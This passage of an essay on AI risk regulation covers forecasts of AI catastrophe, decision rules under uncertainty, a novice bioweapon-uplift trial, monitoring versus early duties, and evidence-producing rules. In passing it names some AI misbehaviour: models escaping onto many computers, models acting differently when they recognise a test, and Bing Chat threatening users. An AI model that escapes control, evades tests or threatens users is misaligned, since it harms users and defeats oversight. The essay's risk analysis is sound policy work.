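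Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good track record doesn't help justify a forecast of a rare event when the forecaster has neither past cases nor a theory. In it, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the first was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

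They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to overestimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and that it can't explain a probability the forecaster can't explain. They would accept policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development.

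This objection is convincing against treating "3% by 2100" as a measurement, but less convincing as a reason to impose no duties. A regulator who rejects a duty that breaks even at 0.2% is also making a probability judgment, either that the risk is lower than that or that the duty wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a defensible political principle, but it has no bearing on the size of the risk. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a forecast with no better reference class than the ones they criticise.

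Another problem with using any such forecast in the break-even rule is that *p* is the risk without the duty, whereas forecasters usually estimate the risk given the precautions they expect people to take. If they give a low number because they expect sensible regulation, a government that cites the number as a reason not to regulate has misread it.

### What forecasters and experts estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 as the best exercise of its kind. Its participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 0.38%.

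These medians come to about 0.04% and 0.005% a year if spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100. Both are below the 0.2% break-even line, but that line assumed a loss of $10 trillion. The bioterrorism estimate implies a value of about $8 million per life, and at that rate the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of some $67,000 trillion. A $2 billion duty that removed 10% of the risk would then break even at an annual probability of about one in three million. Even the superforecasters' median, about one in 20,000, is far above that, so the disagreement between 3% and 0.38% doesn't change the result. The result does depend on whether either number is meaningful and whether the duty would really reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth.

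The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions out of the tournament's 172, with forecasts from 169 participants. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

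Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results give little reason to conclude that the more worried group was right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can yet check forecasts of human-level AI. Such tournaments would provide much less evidence about who can predict AI's consequences than about who can predict its capabilities.

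Ordinary surveys don't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

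In late 2025, a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts from 37 countries about nearer and smaller catastrophes. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy.

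The experts gave their estimates for two futures. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. This goes some way towards separating the risk from the expected response to it. Some of the averages were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
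|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

Whether these numbers justify a duty depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. For dangerous capabilities, the experts estimate that mitigation lowers the probability of catastrophe by about ten percentage points over five years, or two a year. If the loss is $100 billion, the minimum that counts as catastrophic, the expected saving is $2 billion a year, which equals the cost of the duty in the earlier example. If the loss is a million lives valued at $8 million each, the expected saving is $160 billion a year, so the same estimate can support a duty that costs eighty times as much.

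There are also good reasons to think the estimates are too high. In the two recruitment channels that Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 of 826 invited experts completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. People worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes also tend to put something in every box, which may be why no risk came out below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief and warn that they are not calibrated frequencies.

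The tournament's forecasts for AI catastrophes by 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most of its participants weren't AI risk specialists, and it counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. Nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the participants and how much to the question. The Delphi experts also did not estimate the effect of any particular law. "Pragmatic mitigations" could mean different policies to different people, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% does not give a value of *r* for any actual duty.

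### Choosing without a probability

Some theorists would do without the probability and use the maximin rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls relied on the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but thought it suited only unusual situations in which the person has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who lived by maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

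Applied to technology, maximin would forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a disaster, including the Large Hadron Collider. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed counting only realistic outcomes. That removes the far-fetched cases, but deciding what is realistic requires a rough judgement of probability. Such a judgement is still easier to defend than a precise percentage, and courts make one whenever they distinguish a risk from conjecture.

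Maximin also gives no answer if both regulating and not regulating could end in extinction, because their worst outcomes are then equally bad. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent the development of a medicine that would have stopped a natural pandemic from killing everyone.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar point about strict versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks also forbids regulation. Sunstein proposed a catastrophic-harm precautionary principle instead. Under this principle, when regulators have probabilities, they should give an unlikely catastrophe its full expected weight, and they may pay somewhat more than that to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. When they have no probabilities, they may try to eliminate the worst case, provided that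 this doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

The limit on cost answers much of the objection about imaginable disasters. A duty to maintain a working way to shut down a model would probably pass, whereas a worldwide halt to training would need a much better justification. But cheap precautions add up. A thousand of them at $10 million each cost $10 billion, and people can easily imagine a thousand disasters. Regulators also can't say what cost is too high without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, so Sunstein's principle works best for duties that hardly anyone would mind paying for.

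The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that extreme outcomes can dominate a calculation of expected loss. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $10 billion to the expected loss. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion adds another $10 billion, as does a 0.01% chance of losing $100 trillion, and the total keeps growing as long as larger losses are possible. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If large losses become unlikely much faster than they grow, the tail is thin and the worst cases add almost nothing.

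Weitzman argued that when people have few observations, they should expect a fat tail, because they may have badly underestimated how far outcomes can vary. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach total ruin. Together these assumptions produce the "dismal theorem", in which society would pay an unlimited amount to reduce the risk. Weitzman's practical lesson was that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend almost entirely on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be, not that society should spend without limit.

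William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under these special assumptions. A society that accepted them would spend everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, and real societies don't behave like that. If the loss has any finite limit, the result is no longer infinite. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn about a danger and change their policies before the worst happens, though this argument is weaker if control over AI is lost quickly.

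Weitzman knew that the argument might apply to too many things, and named a handful of comparable threats, including runaway computer systems. He distinguished these from merely imaginable disasters on the grounds that their probabilities were not negligible. Climate scientists can at least estimate a tail from temperature records and physical models, but for AI a fat tail is an assumption. The same assumption could apply to AI's benefits, because AI might avert enormous losses by preventing a pandemic or a war, and a rule that delayed it would give up that protection. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth.

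Weitzman's argument shows that regulators shouldn't base a decision only on the most likely outcome, but it doesn't give them a way to tell a serious hypothesis from a fanciful one.

### How evidence changed the estimate for biological weapons

Experiments can reduce part of the uncertainty about some hypotheses. The clearest example is the fear that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon.

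Early estimates relied on judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts assumed that a high test score would mean practical help in a laboratory.

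Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that assumption. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. The companies' filters against dangerous requests were switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus, in a fully equipped laboratory but without instructors or written procedures.

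Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With only nine successes in total, the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

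Other results suggested a modest benefit. People with AI generally got further through the individual steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers on the hardest planning work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

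The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist, but poor evidence about the worst case, as Hong and colleagues say. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and later models are more capable. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and no participant had to carry out the whole process.

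*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. The study had only 57 participants, and only ten of them took the written and multiple-choice tests. But its models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Together, the results suggest that AI could already supply a lot of knowledge in 2025 and that knowledge was only part of what novices lacked.

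In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues measured how much the laboratory trial changed forecasters' minds. They asked 77 forecasters, including 47 experts in biosecurity or virology, to predict its results. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

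These are sensible changes in response to one trial, but their effect on a decision depends on the size of the loss. If the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a $2 billion duty that removes 10% of the risk breaks even at a probability of 2% a year, and all of these estimates are well below that. If it would cost $10 trillion, the duty breaks even at 0.2%, which was the median estimate after the trial. The right figure for *L* is the average cost of the outbreaks that meet the definition, which could be well above the minimum. An AI duty could also remove only the part of the risk to which AI contributes.

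Developers have drawn a more cautious conclusion about their newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model had reached the lower threshold. It "conservatively" treated the model as if it had, added safeguards, and judged the remaining risk "low, but still not negligible". It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher threshold.

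Anthropic's evidence was also mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Biologists who tested the model rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. But it made errors that knowledgeable users caught and others carried forward, which may help explain why the novices in the earlier trial gained so little.

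Anthropic's caution is consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues looked for an average benefit to novices from 2025 models and did not find a clear one. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help from a much newer model. A regulator who has to prove a risk would find more support in the company's test scores than in the trial, but neither establishes how likely an attack is. If the developer instead has to show that its model is safe, Anthropic's uncertainty would be enough to require safeguards.

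Relying on these thresholds has drawbacks. Anthropic sets them and can change them, as it did in August for novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026). MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the company depends on tests that need a lot of human work, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

Actual use also provides evidence. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked the misuse and put stronger safeguards on its latest models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the scientists were not necessarily trying to make weapons in all five cases. The cases are also weak evidence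 about novices, because the users were trained scientists. But they do show that people bring such work to a commercial model. In November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept biology safeguards on the public version and offered the less restricted one to organisations that apply for access.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

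There is no similar trial for a catastrophic loss of control. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a substitute for cases like this. It starts from the problem that nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe nobody has thought of. People also tend to treat the worst event they have seen as the worst that can happen.

Under their proposal, one team writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, including what might have stopped them. A separate team of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Officials combine the results, and the teams repeat the exercise as they learn more. In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes a year multiplied by the average loss from each. This is the *p* × *L* of the break-even rule, estimated from specific scenarios.

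American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No insurer had ever paid for such an attack, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered downwind, so they could estimate the damage reasonably well. An underwriter would know much less about the damage from an AI model that had escaped onto thousands of computers.

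Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, and psychology suggests a good reason for this. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. An underwriter who did not write the story may be less swayed by it. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible scenario would receive a low probability once someone had to describe it in detail.

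A loss-of-control scenario could use the three conditions from Bengio and colleagues (ability, tendency and access). If an underwriter gives each condition a 10% chance in a given year, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 0.1%. With 30% for each, it is 2.7%. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.2% line, yet many people would struggle to say whether 10% or 30% was the better guess. Multiplying can also mislead if the underwriter treats the conditions as unrelated, since companies might give the most capable models the widest access.

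The advantage is that new evidence can change one estimate without changing all of them. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, is a reason to raise the estimate of what models can do, but it provides little information about the chance of mass deaths. The scenario also gives people something specific to debate when they estimate *r*. If a duty halved the chance that anyone ran such a model with access to critical systems, it would halve the risk from that scenario, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from scenarios that don't need such access.

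The underwriters would have no past claims to check their probabilities against, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts would apply to theirs too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't remove the deepest uncertainty. A regulator could still give the same scenario to several teams and compare their estimates step by step. If the teams agreed about everything except whether a model would try to escape, the regulator would know which experiment to fund next.

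## What it is worth to wait for evidence

A government that imposes no duty this year can still impose one next year, when it may know more. The break-even rule leaves this option out because it assumes the government decides only once. Whether to wait depends on how much the government will probably learn and on what could go wrong in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long, which arises because AI changes faster than people can study it. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

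Rules based on computing power show how an early choice can go out of date. Some governments use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers must take extra precautions. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent scientists can rarely repeat the work. A government could wait for years and learn little if companies have no reason to tell it more.

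### The Collingridge dilemma

The problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that while a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

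Controlling a technology becomes slow because people come to depend on it and its makers gain the money and allies to defend it. This may already be happening with AI. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models support products in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a model after release disrupts the organisations that use it.

Regulators have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that they have coped well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. For example, scientists can predict the damage from a new and poorly understood factory process if it emits a known pollutant. Regulators have also coped well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where serious accidents are rare and hard to predict, because engineers could build in several layers of protection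 and a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the plants and aircraft.

Regulators have struggled more with newly discovered ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people and governments react, and with capabilities that are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI raises all three problems, but to different degrees for different hypotheses. An AI-assisted biological attack would cause harm through a pathogen, which is a familiar mechanism, while loss of control would be a new one. Regulators have only a few frontier developers to oversee, as with nuclear plant operators, but this helps little once a developer has published a model's weights.

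The article also notes that regulation has usually come late, even where it worked. Countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. That counts as a success only because the damage was gradual and the environment recovered enough. Catching up later is much less attractive if the first serious accident could be irreversible.

Collingridge's answer was to make mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several methods, such as keeping other technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. A hospital, for example, might keep a way to work without a particular AI model, so that a regulator could withdraw the model without closing the hospital. Such measures are useful even if nobody knows yet what will go wrong.

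### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why an irreversible choice needs a stronger justification than a reversible one. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it in future. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a dam would be worth 12, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The valley is worth 10 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But the planner could wait a year and find out what the valley is worth. If it is worth 0, the planner builds the dam and gains 11, having lost 1 in electricity sales during the delay. If it is worth 20, the planner keeps the valley and gains 20. Waiting therefore yields 15.5 on average, 3.5 more than building immediately. Henry showed that planners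 who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

Both sides of the argument about AI can use this result. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, like flooding the valley, whereas a government that forbids publication for a year can allow it afterwards. But regulation has irreversible effects too. A company can't recover what it spent on complying with a mistaken rule, and a rule may acquire defenders who keep it in place. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that climate policy has the same two kinds of irreversibility, and that one is a reason to act early while the other is a reason to wait. Which is the better choice depends on how large each effect is.

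### A two-period example

Suppose a catastrophic-risk hypothesis has a 5% probability of being true. If it is true, a catastrophe costing 1,000 has a 1% chance of happening in the first period and a 10% chance in the second, when the technology is more capable. The units could be billions of dollars.

A duty costs 1 per period and halves the chance of catastrophe. Monitoring costs 0.1. If the hypothesis is true, monitoring has an 80% chance of revealing this after the first period, in which case the regulator imposes the duty for the second. Monitoring never gives a false alarm.

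With no measures at all, the expected harm is 5% × 1% × 1,000 = 0.5 in the first period and 5 in the second. The three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Cost of duty and monitoring | Expected harm, first period | Expected harm, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Impose the duty now | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| Monitor first | 0.14 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.64 |

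A regulator who monitors pays 0.1 for certain and has a 4% chance of paying another 1 for the duty. The expected harm in the second period is 2.5 with a warning and 5 without one. Weighted at 80% and 20%, these average 3.

Monitoring first is better for two reasons. An immediate duty costs 1 in the first period and prevents only 0.25 of harm. The hypothesis is also probably false, and if it is, a regulator who monitors first avoids the cost of the duty entirely.

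The ranking is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Do nothing | Impose the duty now | Monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 4.75 | 3.64 |
| The chance of catastrophe is already 10% in the first period | 10.00 | 7.00 | 8.14 |
| Monitoring detects a true hypothesis only 10% of the time | 5.50 | 4.75 | 5.36 |
| An early duty cuts the risk by only 10% | 5.50 | 6.95 | 3.64 |
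| A late duty cuts the risk by only 10% | 5.50 | 4.75 | 5.24 |

If the danger is already high, monitoring exposes people to too much harm while the regulator learns. Acting now is better if the chance of harm in the first period exceeds about 5.4%, or if monitoring detects a true hypothesis less than about 35% of the time.

The last two rows correspond to the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma. An early duty may be weak because nobody yet knows what to require. The total of 6.95 applies if the weak rule stays in force in both periods. If the regulator could improve it in time for the second period, the total would fall to 4.95, which is still worse than monitoring first. A late duty may be weak because companies have built their products around unsafe models and can't easily change them. Whether regulators should wait therefore depends partly on whether safety engineers will learn faster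 than companies become dependent on existing systems.

The result depends less on the probability of the hypothesis. With the other assumptions unchanged, monitoring first is the best of the three policies for any probability between about 0.3% and 12%. Two forecasters who estimate 0.5% and 10% should both choose it, so a regulator may not need to decide which of them is right.

### When silence is reassuring

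A regulator also has options between acting now and monitoring first. For example, it could decide today that the duty will apply from the second period, whatever anyone finds out. This costs 4.00 in total, less than an immediate duty, because it avoids paying for protection while the danger is small. It is also the best policy when monitoring detects only 10% of true hypotheses. Poor monitoring can therefore be a reason to set a future date for the duty, rather than impose it immediately, if the danger is still some way off.

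If the danger is already 10% in the first period, the regulator could impose the duty now while monitoring, and lift it if the monitoring finds nothing. That costs 6.64, compared with 7.00 for keeping the duty in both periods. But lifting the duty makes sense only if the monitoring is good.

By the break-even rule, the duty is worth its cost in the second period if the hypothesis is more than 2% likely to be true. Before any monitoring, the probability is 5%. If monitoring that would detect a true hypothesis 80% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1%, and the regulator can reasonably leave companies alone. If monitoring that would detect it only 10% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 4.5%, so the regulator should impose the duty even though it has found no evidence of danger.

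People who say there is no evidence of a risk therefore need to explain how likely it is that anyone would have found some. The example also shows that a regulator shouldn't always wait for proof. It should act in the second period on any evidence that leaves the probability above 2%, because the burden of the duty is small compared with the possible loss.

### What the example leaves out

Some simplifications make little difference. Adding the losses of the two periods counts a second catastrophe even if the first destroyed everything, but this changes the total for doing nothing by only 0.05. If monitoring raised a false alarm 10% of the time, the total for monitoring first would rise from 3.64 to about 3.74.

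The cost of the duty matters more. A duty that delayed useful medicines or scientific work might cost far more than its paperwork. If the duty cost 2 per period instead of 1, imposing it now would cost 6.75, worse than doing nothing, while monitoring first would cost 3.68.

The example also assumes that a warning leads to action, but legislators may argue about what the warning means or pass a law after the danger has arrived. If monitoring works 80% of the time, acting now is better when fewer than about 43% of warnings would lead to a duty in time.

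Finally, the example assumes that evidence arrives because the regulator pays for it, and that neither companies nor duties affect it. This is probably the least realistic assumption, since companies hold much of the evidence and a duty can make them produce more.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from getting evidence. The paper accepts that governments need evidence, but argues that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will consistently neglect some risks.

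Companies choose what evidence to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and many of them have worked for, or taken money from, companies that regulation would affect.

Unprecedented failures are especially easy to miss. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. In terms of the two-period example, the engineers treated the results of weak monitoring as if they came from strong monitoring.

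Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more proof in order to delay regulation. This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that a particular demand for evidence is wrong, since someone with no financial interest could ask for the same proof.

More usefully, they argue that ignorance justifies some duties and not others. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that is how the government will find out more.

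They propose 15 measures of this kind. For example, developers would register their most advanced models, have outsiders assess the risks, report how people use the models after release and document how to shut them down. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and other states have since passed their own laws.

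The proposal also addresses companies' incentive to avoid looking for risks. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the record in court. A company that looks hard for risks may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. If every developer had to keep such records, none could gain by staying ignorant, and courts could compare one company's precautions with those of its competitors.

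Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, but this is less reassuring for a smaller company that has made no such promise. The second objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. But politicians can also overreact to an alarming report.

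In the two-period example, if monitoring alone detects only 10% of true hypotheses and a reporting duty would raise this to 80%, the duty would reduce the cost of monitoring first from 5.36 to 3.64. It would therefore be worth having at any cost up to about 1.7, which is more than the full safety duty costs in a period. It would be worth much less if nobody read the reports or if companies filled them with reassuring generalities.

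One of the papers Casper and colleagues criticise is a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others. It argued that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues found its recommendations too vague to use and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies.

In 2025 Bommasani and a partly different group made a more detailed proposal, much closer to Casper's. They argued that governments facing the evidence dilemma should not remain idle, because policy can help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to tell the public more about their safety practices, and track harms after release. They also asked for legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to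 test its safeguards. They too warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

Both groups support duties that produce information. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda includes a similar request to governments, and California's legislators gave the same reason for requiring incident reports. The two groups still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it imposes stronger duties.

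### If-then commitments

A government can settle part of that disagreement in advance. In an if-then commitment, a government or company states what it will do if particular evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues point out that governments already use such plans in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about when the evidence will appear, or whether it ever will, can still cooperate on the response. A sceptic who is sure that no model will ever help a novice build a weapon can accept a strict duty that applies only if one does, because the sceptic expects the duty never to take effect.

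In the two-period example, a commitment makes it more likely that a warning leads to a duty in time, because legislators would have debated the rule before the emergency and companies would have had time to prepare. But the bargain works only if both sides trust whoever decides whether the condition has been met.

Many developers have made commitments of this kind voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' safety frameworks describe measures, such as access restrictions, that the companies plan to introduce for more capable models. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model reaches one. Bengio and colleagues also say there is little evidence of how well such practices work.

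The choice of trigger matters as much as the response. A disaster is easy to recognise, but a duty triggered by one would come too late for its victims. A test of dangerous capabilities comes earlier, but its result may be ambiguous, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The commitment should therefore also specify what happens when nobody can tell whether the condition has been met, as with Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons.

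A trigger in law is harder to change than a company's own threshold, which makes the promise more credible but a badly chosen trigger harder to fix. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the duty into the statute and letting an agency update the test.

Triggers can relax duties as well as impose them. A law might lift a restriction after a set number of years unless the regulator finds continuing evidence of danger. This would partly address the concern about entrenched rules, but the lack of evidence would be reassuring only if monitoring were good.

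### Sorting risks by the time left

Regulators can't study every hypothesis at once, so they need some way to decide which ones can wait. The World Internet Conference's advice on when to monitor and when to test before release is part of a scheme from November 2026 that sorts risks by their potential consequences and their urgency. Consequences depend on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it could spread and how much time remains to intervene. This gives four responses:

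| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep ways to intervene |
| Less urgent | Routine oversight and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

Fraud with cloned voices would probably belong at the top left, since each case does limited harm but criminals can repeat it quickly. Effects on employment could be widespread but build up slowly, so governments have time to measure them and adjust training or support for workers. In the top-right category, developers that find dangerous capabilities might add safeguards, restrict use or postpone release.

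This broadly agrees with the two-period example. A regulator can reasonably monitor when little harm is likely in the first period and a duty imposed later would still work. It should act sooner if either condition fails.

The scheme is hardest to apply to catastrophes that have never happened. Loss of control has caused no mass deaths, so it is not urgent when judged by the harm already occurring, but it could be very urgent when judged by the time left to intervene. The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for urgency and doesn't say how to weigh its three parts. It recommends caution about any advance that could lead towards superintelligence until developers have shown that such systems are safe and controllable. Someone who expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as the Institute for Security and Technology does, could put the same risk under long-term monitoring.

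A risk can also move between categories. The World Internet Conference expects that the time left will shrink as companies connect AI to critical systems, and that some risks will become routine as safeguards improve. It therefore recommends regular reviews, which would also let regulators check their earlier guess about the time left.

### Slowing the technology while people learn

A government could slow AI development to give people more time to learn, instead of choosing when to regulate. Several recent economic models examine this option, with different assumptions about how people learn. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises two of them. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks over time, which favours gradual adoption. In a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, people learn by using the technology,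 which generally favours faster adoption.

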